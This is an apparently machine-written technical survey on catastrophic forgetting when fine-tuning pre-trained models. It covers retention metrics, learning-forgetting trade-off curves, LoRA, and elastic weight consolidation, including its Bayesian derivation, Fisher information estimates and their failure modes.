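# Continual-learning constraints for preserving a pre-trained model's abilities during fine-tuning

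## Forgetting during fine-tuning and how it is measured

Fine-tuning trains an existing neural network further on a narrower body of data to teach it a new task or subject. This often damages abilities the network already had. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of this kind, and continual learning is the field that studies how one network can learn tasks in sequence without it. Many remedies for forgetting in language models come from that field. They constrain training by limiting how much, or in which directions, new data can change the network.

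A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the change. Pre-training repeats these steps on a large and varied dataset. A language model is pre-trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in ordinary text. Standard fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and takes more gradient steps, but computes the loss only on data from the new task.

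A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how fine-tuning can cause forgetting. Suppose an old ability depends only on $a$, with loss $(a-1)^2$, and a new task depends on $a+b$, with loss $(a+b-3)^2$. Pre-training has left the model at $a=1$, $b=0$, where the old loss is 0 and the new loss is 4. The gradient of the new loss is −4 for both weights, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes the model to $a=1.4$, $b=0.4$. The new loss falls to 1.44 and the old loss rises to 0.16. From here on, reducing the old loss would require lowering $a$, but the updates use only the gradient of the new loss, which raises it. When the new loss reaches zero, the model is at $a=2$, $b=1$, and the old loss is 1.

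Yet $a=1$, $b=2$ would have solved both tasks perfectly. Standard fine-tuning misses that solution because the new data contains no information about which weight the old ability depends on and which could change freely.

### Where the problem comes from

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the effect in 1989, in experiments described by French (1999) in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five trials of the new ones, 1% after ten and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first far more gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks meant to model human memory,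 and none of the modified networks in that study prevented it. The underlying tension was already known as the stability-plasticity dilemma, which Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces to his own work of 1980. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explain that a system with too much plasticity keeps losing what it has stored, while one with too much stability cannot learn anything new. In fine-tuning, plasticity is how much the model improves on the new task, and stability is seen in retention, which is how much of its earlier performance it keeps.

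### When the old task is all of pre-training

Classic continual-learning experiments train a network on a sequence of tasks. For instance, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained networks on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit problem, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. In such experiments, the researcher has the data and a test set for every task and knows when one task ends and the next begins.

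When someone fine-tunes a pre-trained language model, the old "task" is everything the model learned in pre-training, and most of the pre-training data is usually unavailable. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) treats the gradient on that data as an unknown that the method has to estimate. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses surrogate datasets in place of the original data, and reports less forgetting when the surrogates cover a wider range of material. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that text generated by the model itself can serve as a substitute, though most of its experiments use models of at most 46 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

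Nobody has a full list of the abilities to protect. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 14 kinds of ability had been tested in each of 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models. Nine of the studies covered factual knowledge. Seven of the abilities, including tool use, citation and keeping to commitments over a long conversation, were not tested in any of the studies. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that some abilities a developer would want to keep have no test set.

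### The accuracy matrix

For a list of tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed measures that are still in use. After the model finishes each task, the researcher tests it on all of them and records the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

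Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score right after the model learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

Forgetting is large negative backward transfer. A positive value means that later training improved an earlier task. Here is an invented case with two tasks:

| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
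| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.725, and backward transfer is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. A second model that ended at 0.88 on task 1 and 0.57 on task 2 would have the same average accuracy but a backward transfer of only −0.02. The two measures should be read together, because a model that learns nothing new also has a backward transfer of zero.

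Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single unprotected network on twenty rotated-digit tasks in sequence, with five passes over each task's data, and measured an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer of −0.40. Twenty separate small networks, one per task, reached 0.67 with no backward transfer. The single network reached 0.89 when it was trained on all the tasks shuffled together, so it had ample capacity for all twenty, and its low accuracy in the first case came from the order of the data.

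Researchers still report backward transfer for language models that learn several tasks in a row. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports −18.5% for its baseline on a Qwen3 model and −4.3% when a gradient-based filter chose the training examples. Much of the baseline's loss was on grade-school mathematics, where performance fell by 32.5% after training on medical exam questions.

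### Measuring retention in a language model

When the first task is pre-training, $R_{1,1}$ has no natural value. Researchers usually replace it with the model's average score on a set of general benchmarks before fine-tuning, and measure forgetting as the drop in that average afterwards. They compare this drop with the gain on the new task. Joshi and colleagues define both as differences in accuracy between the fine-tuned and the original model. Their general average covers nine categories, including code, mathematics, general knowledge and two safety tests: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests.

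The amount of forgetting reported depends on how it is defined. *InstructReplay* (2026) averages the declines over five benchmarks but counts any improvement as zero. If one of two benchmarks rises by 6 points and the other falls by 6, a plain average shows no forgetting, while this rule gives 3 points. *InstructReplay* also reports the largest single decline, which an average can obscure. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* uses separate scores for forgetting among the tasks in the fine-tuning sequence and for the loss of general knowledge relative to the original model. A method that does well on the first score could still do badly on the second.

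Another option is to measure the loss on held-out general text, which is closer to what pre-training optimised and doesn't require a list of abilities to test. But *Replay on Demand* (2026), which uses this measure alongside task-based tests, cautions that a change in the loss may not reflect a change in what the model can do.

Average scores can also hide forgetting because gains on some questions offset losses on others, even though recalling one new fact does not make up for losing another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after, then subtracts the number expected from guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after fine-tuning, but 12% of the questions flip from right to wrong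 and another 12% flip from wrong to right. If the model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, its 30% of wrong answers imply that it also got about 10% of the questions right by luck. If 30% of those lucky answers go wrong the second time, guessing explains 3 of the 12 points, and the remaining 9 count as forgetting. With this measure, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training pipelines, less than they had expected from the continual-learning literature.

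A wrong answer after fine-tuning does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues observed models specialised for code replying to a simple question about a US president and then continuing into program code, which made the answer hard to extract. Researchers had seen a similar effect in early work. French describes networks that seemed to have lost everything but relearned it very quickly, although later work found cases where the loss was deeper. The distinction may not matter much to a user, but it matters when choosing a remedy, because a few examples in the prompt can bring back an ability that is merely hard to reach.

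The choice of benchmarks probably matters more than the formula. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data and saw almost no change on standard tests of knowledge (+0.4%) and instruction following (+0.7%), but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. They count any harmful drift as forgetting, including changes in style. That definition is broad, since shorter answers are not obviously a lost ability, but the multilingual drop would count under a narrower one too. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage in their runs was on tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a worked solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Yet multiple-choice tests are common because they take the least compute to run. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) measured forgetting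 only on three multiple-choice tests, and may have understated it.

A short list of test categories may be enough for choosing training settings such as the learning rate. Across the settings that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores in most of their nine categories rose and fell together, and three categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. This result offers less assurance about abilities outside the nine, such as multilingual use.

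### The trade-off curve

One fine-tuned model is poor evidence about a method, because any method forgets less if it changes the model less, a point that Biderman and colleagues call trivial. A learning rate of zero, for example, gives perfect retention. Comparing the methods' trade-off curves is more useful. To draw a method's curve, researchers run it at several strengths, by varying its learning rate or the weight on a penalty, and plot new-task score against retention for each run. Many papers draw only the outer edge, the Pareto frontier, which leaves out any setting that another setting matches or beats on both measures.

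One method dominates another if, for every point on the other's curve, it has a point at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose method A can gain 10 points on the new task with a drop of 1 in general ability, or 20 points with a drop of 3. If method B drops 2 and 6 points for the same gains, A dominates. If B can also gain 30 points with a drop of 7, and A cannot gain 30 however much general ability it loses, neither dominates and the choice depends on how much loss is tolerable.

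Researchers then need a way to weigh gains on the new task against losses in general ability. Joshi and colleagues add the gain and the change in general ability with equal weight. They also measure the largest gain available within a fixed limit on the drop in general ability, but the result can be sensitive to the limit chosen. On bar exam questions, they compared standard fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy that has seen the correct one. With a limit of 2 points, standard fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 8.6. With a limit of 3 points, standard fine-tuning still gained 7.3, while self-distillation gained 18.5.

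Changing the settings of standard fine-tuning can preserve much more general ability in exchange for a small loss on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per step) lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but reduced the loss of general ability by 9.27 points. Researchers who tuned this baseline only for the new-task score would have picked the other setting, making almost any remedy look good by comparison. Thede and colleagues used one fixed training recipe, so the drops they report are better evidence of which abilities are fragile than of how much forgetting is unavoidable.

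The dispute over LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, depends on the same point. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it to save memory, not to prevent forgetting. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and trains an addition to it, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$, with a scaling factor on $BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, trains 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pre-trained model, and afterwards the scaled product can be added into $W_0$ without slowing the model down. The rank restricts the form of the change to $W_0$ but not its size.

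Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. After instruction training on code, the average score on their three general benchmarks was 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. But when they varied the length of training, LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning had the better one for instruction training on mathematics. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces their main pattern when each method uses only the learning rate that is best for the new task. When the learning rate can vary, it reports that some fully fine-tuned model always beats LoRA on both learning and forgetting. However, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) swept the main settings of full fine-tuning, LoRA and its own method, which updates a small selection of slots in a memory layer,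 and found that its own method dominated the other two.

Continual learning offers three families of constraint that might shift the curve itself. Penalties add a term to the loss that grows as the model's weights or outputs move away from their starting values. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance, which in the two-weight model above would keep $a$ near its starting value and leave $b$ free to change. Replay mixes old examples, or substitutes for them, into the new-task data, so that the loss again depends on the old ability. Gradient constraints, such as gradient episodic memory, alter each update rather than the loss function, so that, to a first approximation, the update does not raise the loss on a small store of old examples.

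## Elastic weight consolidation: penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and compared its penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that matter most to the old task. They expected a good solution to the new task to lie close to the old one, because many weight settings in a large network perform equally well.

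### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats the weights, written together as $\theta$, as uncertain. Training on the old data leaves a probability distribution over $\theta$, the posterior, which is high for weights that fit those data well. When new data arrive, the old posterior becomes the prior, or starting point, for another application of Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

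This step assumes only that the two datasets are independent for any given $\theta$. If the new-task loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answers, as is usual, then $\log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta)$ is minus that loss. The old data therefore affects the result only through $\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}})$, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network.

EWC replaces the old posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old weights $\theta^*$. This is the Laplace approximation, and Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out what it requires. The old training must have reached a local minimum, so that the slope at $\theta^*$ is zero. The surface around that minimum must also be roughly quadratic, at least as far out as the new training will travel. Then

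$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*) + \text{constant}$$

where the matrix $H$, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives and so describes how sharply the surface curves in each direction.

For a model with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries. EWC avoids computing $H$ by replacing it with $N_{\text{old}}F$, where $N_{\text{old}}$ is the number of old examples and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher information measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the weights change slightly, and computing it requires only first derivatives. According to Huszár, this replacement assumes near-perfect predictions on the old data. EWC also ignores any prior on the weights from before the old training.

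The matrix $F$ is as large as $H$, so EWC keeps only its diagonal, one value $F_i$ per weight. That amounts to assuming that the cost of changing several weights together is the sum of the costs of changing each one alone. A strength setting $\lambda$ then takes the place of $N_{\text{old}}$, which gives the loss that EWC minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

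From here on the old data are unnecessary. A developer has to keep just two extra numbers per weight, $\theta_i^*$ and $F_i$.

The derivation, taken literally, would also determine $\lambda$. If the training loss is an average over examples, $\lambda$ should be the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. For a language model pre-trained on a billion passages and fine-tuned on ten thousand examples, that ratio is 100,000, and the penalty would keep almost every weight from changing. In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$ to balance learning the new task against retaining old abilities, so the probabilistic argument mainly justifies the shape of the penalty.

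The original method is slightly wrong for three or more tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a penalty for each finished task, anchored at the weights the model had when it finished that task. Huszár shows that this counts early tasks twice, because the penalty for task A has already shaped the weights at the end of task B. Suppose a single weight has a Fisher value of 1 on both tasks, and its best value is 0 for A and 2 for B. With $\lambda=1$, it correctly ends task B at 1. During task C, the penalties anchored at 0 and 1 pull it towards 0.5, but the correct penalty would pull it towards 1. Huszár proposes using a single penalty instead, anchored at the latest weights and scaled by the summed Fisher values. The problem does not arise for a developer who fine-tunes a pre-trained model only once.

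### A worked example

Take a model with two weights, an old optimum at $(0,0)$ and Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. The new loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2]$, which is lowest at $(1,1)$. With $\lambda=1$, EWC minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10\,\theta_1^2+0.1\,\theta_2^2\right]$$

The derivative for each weight is zero at the minimum, so $\theta_i - 1 + F_i\theta_i = 0$ and $\theta_i = 1/(1+F_i)$. The important weight hardly moves, while the unimportant one moves most of the way to its new-task optimum. The table compares elastic weight consolidation with standard fine-tuning and with an equal penalty on both weights, tuned to give the same old-task loss as elastic weight consolidation.

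| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty, strength 6.8 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.76 |
| EWC, $\lambda=1$ | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.417 |

The new-task loss starts at 1, so EWC reduces it more than twice as much for the same damage to the old task.

The uniform penalty is called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". It adds $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$ to the loss, which pulls weights towards their pre-trained values $\theta^*$, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. L2-SP needs no old data, which is useful when the pre-training data are unavailable. But it doesn't account for which weights matter, so it can protect $\theta_1$ only by restricting changes to $\theta_2$ as well.

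This is an easy case for EWC because the old loss is exactly quadratic, the weights do not interact, and one Fisher value is a hundred times the other. If the two values were equal, EWC and L2-SP would be the same method.

### The original experiments and a replication

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, which made the tasks equally hard but gave each a different solution. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, making 20 passes through each dataset and never returning to earlier ones. Under standard training, accuracy on the first task dropped once the second began. A penalty applied equally to all weights reduced that drop considerably, but the network then could not learn the second task properly. With EWC,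 it learned the later tasks and retained the first. On a longer sequence of tasks, the error rate rose only modestly.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also measured how far the tasks' Fisher matrices overlapped, to see how one network accommodated several tasks. When two tasks differed only in how the pixels in a small central patch of the image were shuffled, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When the shuffle covered almost the whole image, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, which makes sense because the ten possible answers had not changed.

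In the second experiment, each agent had to learn ten Atari games, picked at random from 19 that a separate network could learn to play at human level. The games came up in random order, and earlier ones were repeated. Each game's score ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, less than the score for playing a single game at human level. Agents with EWC learned several games, but their total was lower than that of ten separate networks.

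The Atari result is harder to interpret than the MNIST one. Besides EWC, the agent had a store of recent play for each game, some game-specific parameters, and a module that identified the current game. EWC protected a game only after the agent had practised it for 20 million frames. The experiment therefore shows that EWC can be useful as part of a larger system, but it is weaker evidence of how EWC would perform alone.

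Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) at the Swiss university EPFL repeated the MNIST work in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, using shuffled digits and adding a version with ten rotations from 0° to 90°. EWC again forgot less than standard training or a uniform penalty, especially on the first task, but sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well. The advantage was smaller than the original paper might suggest. Over ten shuffled tasks, EWC was clearly better only on the first, because standard training did not forget much either. On rotated digits, EWC was better on the first task and overall.

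Loke and colleagues could not fully match the original accuracy and suspected that some training details had not been disclosed. In their three-task comparison, they used momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, for standard training and the uniform penalty but not for EWC. Some of EWC's better retention in that comparison may therefore come from smaller weight changes. They also found that the original early-stopping rule, which halts training when error on all tasks so far begins to rise, cut most tasks to about two passes through the data. Because forgetting raises this error, the rule limited forgetting by itself.

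### Estimating the Fisher information

The diagonal Fisher value for weight $i$ is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

The outer average runs over old inputs $x$. The inner average runs over possible answers $y$, each weighted by the probability that the model itself gives it. For each answer, the formula squares the gradient of its log-probability, so a weight scores highly if a small change to it would noticeably alter the model's probabilities. (The same matrix is the curvature of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the basis of penalties on a model's outputs.)

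Many programs instead compute the empirical Fisher, which uses only the correct answer recorded in the dataset. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that this is not a sample-based estimate of the true Fisher, despite its name, because the recorded answer does not come from the model's own distribution. The two quantities agree if the model can represent the process that produced the data and has seen enough of it. Large networks usually violate the second condition by fitting their training data almost perfectly. The gradient on every example is then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, even though the loss surface generally still curves. An unbiased estimate of the true Fisher need not take more compute, since one answer per input, drawn from the model's probabilities, is enough.

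van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, traces much of the confusion to the original EWC paper, which did not explain the computation and came without official code. Later programmers filled the gap in different ways. Van de Ven compared five of them on Split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided into five tasks of two classes each:

| Computation | What it squares | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
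|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Gradient for every class, weighted by the model's probability | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, on a random subset of the old data | 84.57 | 668 |
| Sampled answer | Gradient for one class drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | Gradient for the correct class | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched empirical | Sum of the correct-class gradients over 128 examples | 83.38 | 667 |
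| No penalty | | 69.53 | 627 |

All five versions beat standard training by about 14 points. The exact versions scored 1.6 points higher than the rest, but I think this lead is suggestive at best because the standard errors were around 0.7 points. On Split MNIST, an easier test, every version reached about 99%, compared with 85% without a penalty.

The batched version is probably the most common, because PyTorch, the usual programming library, normally returns one combined gradient for a batch of examples. Two popular continual-learning packages, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version. It is also the crudest, because gradients from different examples can cancel before they are squared. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3 for some weight, the average of their squares is 9, but the square of their sum is zero. The best $\lambda$ for the batched version was orders of magnitude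 larger than for the exact one. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another paper can therefore be useless, and a comparison that uses a poorly tuned $\lambda$ is weak evidence against EWC.

### Weights that matter only jointly

Keeping only the diagonal of $F$ makes the penalty inaccurate when the old task depends on a combination of weights. Suppose the old loss is $5(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$ and training starts at $(0,0)$. Both diagonal Fisher values are 10. If the new task's optimum is $(1,-1)$, moving there leaves the old loss at zero because the changes cancel. But EWC with $\lambda=1$ stops at $(0.091,-0.091)$, where the new-task loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.83. The penalty can also be too small. If both weights move to 1, the old loss rises to 20 while the penalty is only 10. If the old loss depended on the sum of a hundred weights in the same way and they all moved equally, the penalty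 would be a hundred times too small.

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep the interactions between weights in the same layer. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that block of the matrix has 100 million entries. They approximate it as the Kronecker product of two 100-by-100 matrices, one calculated from the layer's inputs and the other from the curvature at its outputs, so they store only 20,000 numbers. A network with this penalty learned 50 shuffled versions of MNIST in turn and averaged over 90% accuracy, almost as good as training on all the data together. Diagonal penalties did substantially worse. With the diagonal version of their method, they found no $\lambda$ that balanced the first task and the latest well. This is good evidence that interactions matter, though the network had only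 two hidden layers of 100 units.

The diagonal can fail more completely in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, calculated the full empirical Fisher matrix for a model small enough to allow it. Keeping only the diagonal gave a relative error close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. But the gradients from different examples nearly all lay along one line, especially when the images were very noisy. At high noise, the model's task is close to returning a scaled copy of its input, so every example produces much the same correction to the weights.

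A matrix with a single direction, a rank-1 matrix, can therefore stand in for most of $F$. With $\mu$ as the average gradient and $c$ as a scale factor, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\left(\mu^\top(\theta-\theta^*)\right)^2$$

Penalising movement only along the average gradient $\mu$ requires storing one number per weight, as the diagonal does, but leaves all other directions free. It also relies on the old training having stopped a little short of its optimum, because at an exact minimum the average gradient is zero and has no direction.

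Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in 20 tasks of 50 classes. They scored the generated images by their statistical distance from real ones, where lower is better. A model trained on all 20 tasks at once scored 11.7. After the full sequence, the rank-1 penalty alone scored 74.3 and the diagonal one 86.1, though the rank-1 version showed slightly more forgetting. The rank-1 penalty gave a clear gain when combined with distillation, in which the model also learns to match its previous version on images that version generated. Distillation scored 69.0 alone, 73.8 with the diagonal penalty and 48.5 with the rank-1 penalty.

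Their explanation is that solutions to different tasks can lie in separate regions of a large network's weight space, where no penalty for moving away from the old weights can reconcile them, and that distillation brings the solutions closer together. That seems plausible, and it counts against the assumption that a good new solution always lies near the old one. However, they report one penalty strength, 15,000, for all tasks, which may suit one form of the penalty better than the other.

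### Large moves away from the old weights

Even a perfect matrix describes the loss surface only near $\theta^*$. Suppose the old loss for some weight is $\theta^4$, which has its minimum at $\theta^* = 0$. The second derivative there is zero, so EWC does not penalise any change to the weight. But the old loss rises by 1 if the new task moves the weight to 1, and by 16 if it moves the weight to 2.

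Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of this kind of error in their own agents. They measured how random noise in the weights of a network trained on the Atari game Breakout affected its score. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher values did less harm than equal noise on every weight, so the Fisher values were informative. But noise confined to directions that should not affect the output, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much harm as the Fisher-scaled noise. They concluded that the method is overconfident that some weights are unimportant. The test cannot separate the effect of distance from that of a poor Fisher estimate, but in either case EWC fails to protect some weights that it should.

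Importance can be recalculated as the weights move, but this requires access to the old data. When Ritter and colleagues recalculated it after each shuffled-digit task, performance did not change significantly. This suggests that recalculation matters little for small networks whose penalties keep them fairly close to earlier solutions, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning at a high learning rate. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, still lists the fixed importance matrix as a limitation, and adds that a single average over all old inputs can understate the importance of a weight that matters a great deal for only a few of them.

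### Confident predictions

A well-trained classifier gives the correct answer a high probability on most of its training examples, and these examples contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability $p$ for the correct one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is $p-1$, and the empirical Fisher uses its square. This is 0.16 at $p=0.6$ and 0.0001 at $p=0.99$, which is 1,600 times smaller. The true Fisher, $p(1-p)$, falls only from 0.24 to 0.0099, so computing it exactly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

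The small Fisher values accurately describe the loss surface near $\theta^*$ but are misleading further away. For example, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of 4.6. If fine-tuning lowers that logit by 6, the model gets the answer wrong and the loss rises by about 1.6. The quadratic approximation predicts a rise of only 0.18 with the true Fisher and 0.002 with the empirical Fisher.

Mislabelled examples contribute heavily to the importance estimates in the empirical Fisher, because the model fits them badly and their gradients are large. Wiest trained small networks on 512 points with 5% of the labels flipped. The flipped points accounted for 78% of the total importance, so the penalty would mostly have protected the network's behaviour on those points.

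Memory aware synapses, an older alternative to EWC, avoids the vanishing values by not using the loss. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) describes it as measuring how much the overall size of the model's output changes when a weight changes, which requires no labels. But because the method uses raw logits, it can strongly protect weights that produce a very negative logit, even when that answer's probability is practically zero and would stay there.

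Synaptic intelligence, another method related to EWC, estimates each weight's importance during the original training by tracking how much the weight contributes to the fall in the loss. It then uses these estimates in a quadratic penalty like EWC's. The method is awkward for fine-tuning because someone who downloads a pre-trained model doesn't have the estimates from its training.

Liu and Chang propose a simpler change, EWC-DR (for "done right"), which reverses the sign of every logit, but only when calculating importance. A confident correct prediction then looks like a confident mistake, so its gradient is large. In the two-answer example, the reversal turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.01, and the squared gradient rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. At $p=0.6$ the squared gradient becomes 0.36, so the most confident examples count most. With many classes, the weights behind the correct answer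 usually dominate the importance scores, although one wrong answer with an exceptionally low logit could still account for a large share. These scores no longer approximate the curvature of the old loss, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

Some of those experiments show very large gains. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Liu and Chang trained a network on 50 classes and then added five at a time. Final accuracy was 58.9% with EWC-DR, 13.7% with memory aware synapses, 5.8% with EWC and 4.8% with synaptic intelligence. When they split the classes evenly into 20 tasks, EWC-DR's lead was smaller. It reached 17.2%, compared with 11.5% for memory aware synapses, 5.3% for EWC and 4.8% for synaptic intelligence. EWC does far worse here than in van de Ven's tests, partly because the network must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told which task an image belongs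 to. The EWC baseline may also be weak, since Liu and Chang built on PyCIL, one of the packages that van de Ven found to use the batched Fisher.

Their test on a pre-trained model for images and text is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. The model had to judge whether a statement matches a pair of photographs. After two further tasks, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 52.1% (close to guessing) with EWC, and from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR. Accuracy on the final task was almost the same for both, at 59.3% and 59.4%, so EWC-DR did not retain more by learning less.

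Wiest found less consistent results. On ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renderings of objects, EWC-DR scored 56.9% and plain EWC 59.8%. On a pixel-labelling task, EWC-DR scored 30.8% and EWC 9.5%. Wiest's own correction divides each example's contribution to the empirical Fisher by the sum of a small constant and the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's output. Confident and uncertain examples then count about equally, except those whose gradient is almost zero. With $\lambda$ chosen on separate validation data, this correction raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 2.0 points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On a sequence of three language tasks, it performed about as well as EWC.

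## Weight penalties in the fine-tuning of large models

EWC needs examples from the old task and memory for the old weights and their Fisher values. Both are easy to provide in small experiments. But someone who fine-tunes a downloaded language model rarely has the pre-training data, and storing two extra numbers for each of several billion weights takes a lot of memory.

### Substitute data and storage

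A weight's Fisher value is an average over old inputs, so a developer who lacks those inputs has to choose substitutes. Researchers have used general instructions with answers, broad benchmarks and commonsense questions. The choice determines which abilities the penalty protects. If a weight matters mainly for Portuguese and the substitute text is all in English, the weight's Fisher value may be close to zero, and fine-tuning can then change it with almost no penalty.

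Substitute data also weakens the derivation of the penalty, which assumes that the original weights are at a minimum of the old loss. Pre-training did not minimise the loss on the substitute data, so that loss may still slope at the original weights. Increasing a weight might lower the loss, while decreasing it would raise the loss. EWC's penalty leaves out this slope, so it is the same for an increase as for an equal decrease. The penalty still discourages large changes to sensitive weights, but its size is a rougher guide to how much a change would reduce the model's abilities.

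Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, put total storage at three times the memory of the original model. The relative increase is smaller during training, because full fine-tuning already needs memory for more than the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* gives 16 bytes per weight with Adam, the usual optimiser: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for Adam's running averages. A model with 3 billion weights would therefore need 48 GB, and the old weights and Fisher values, at four bytes each, would add 24 GB.

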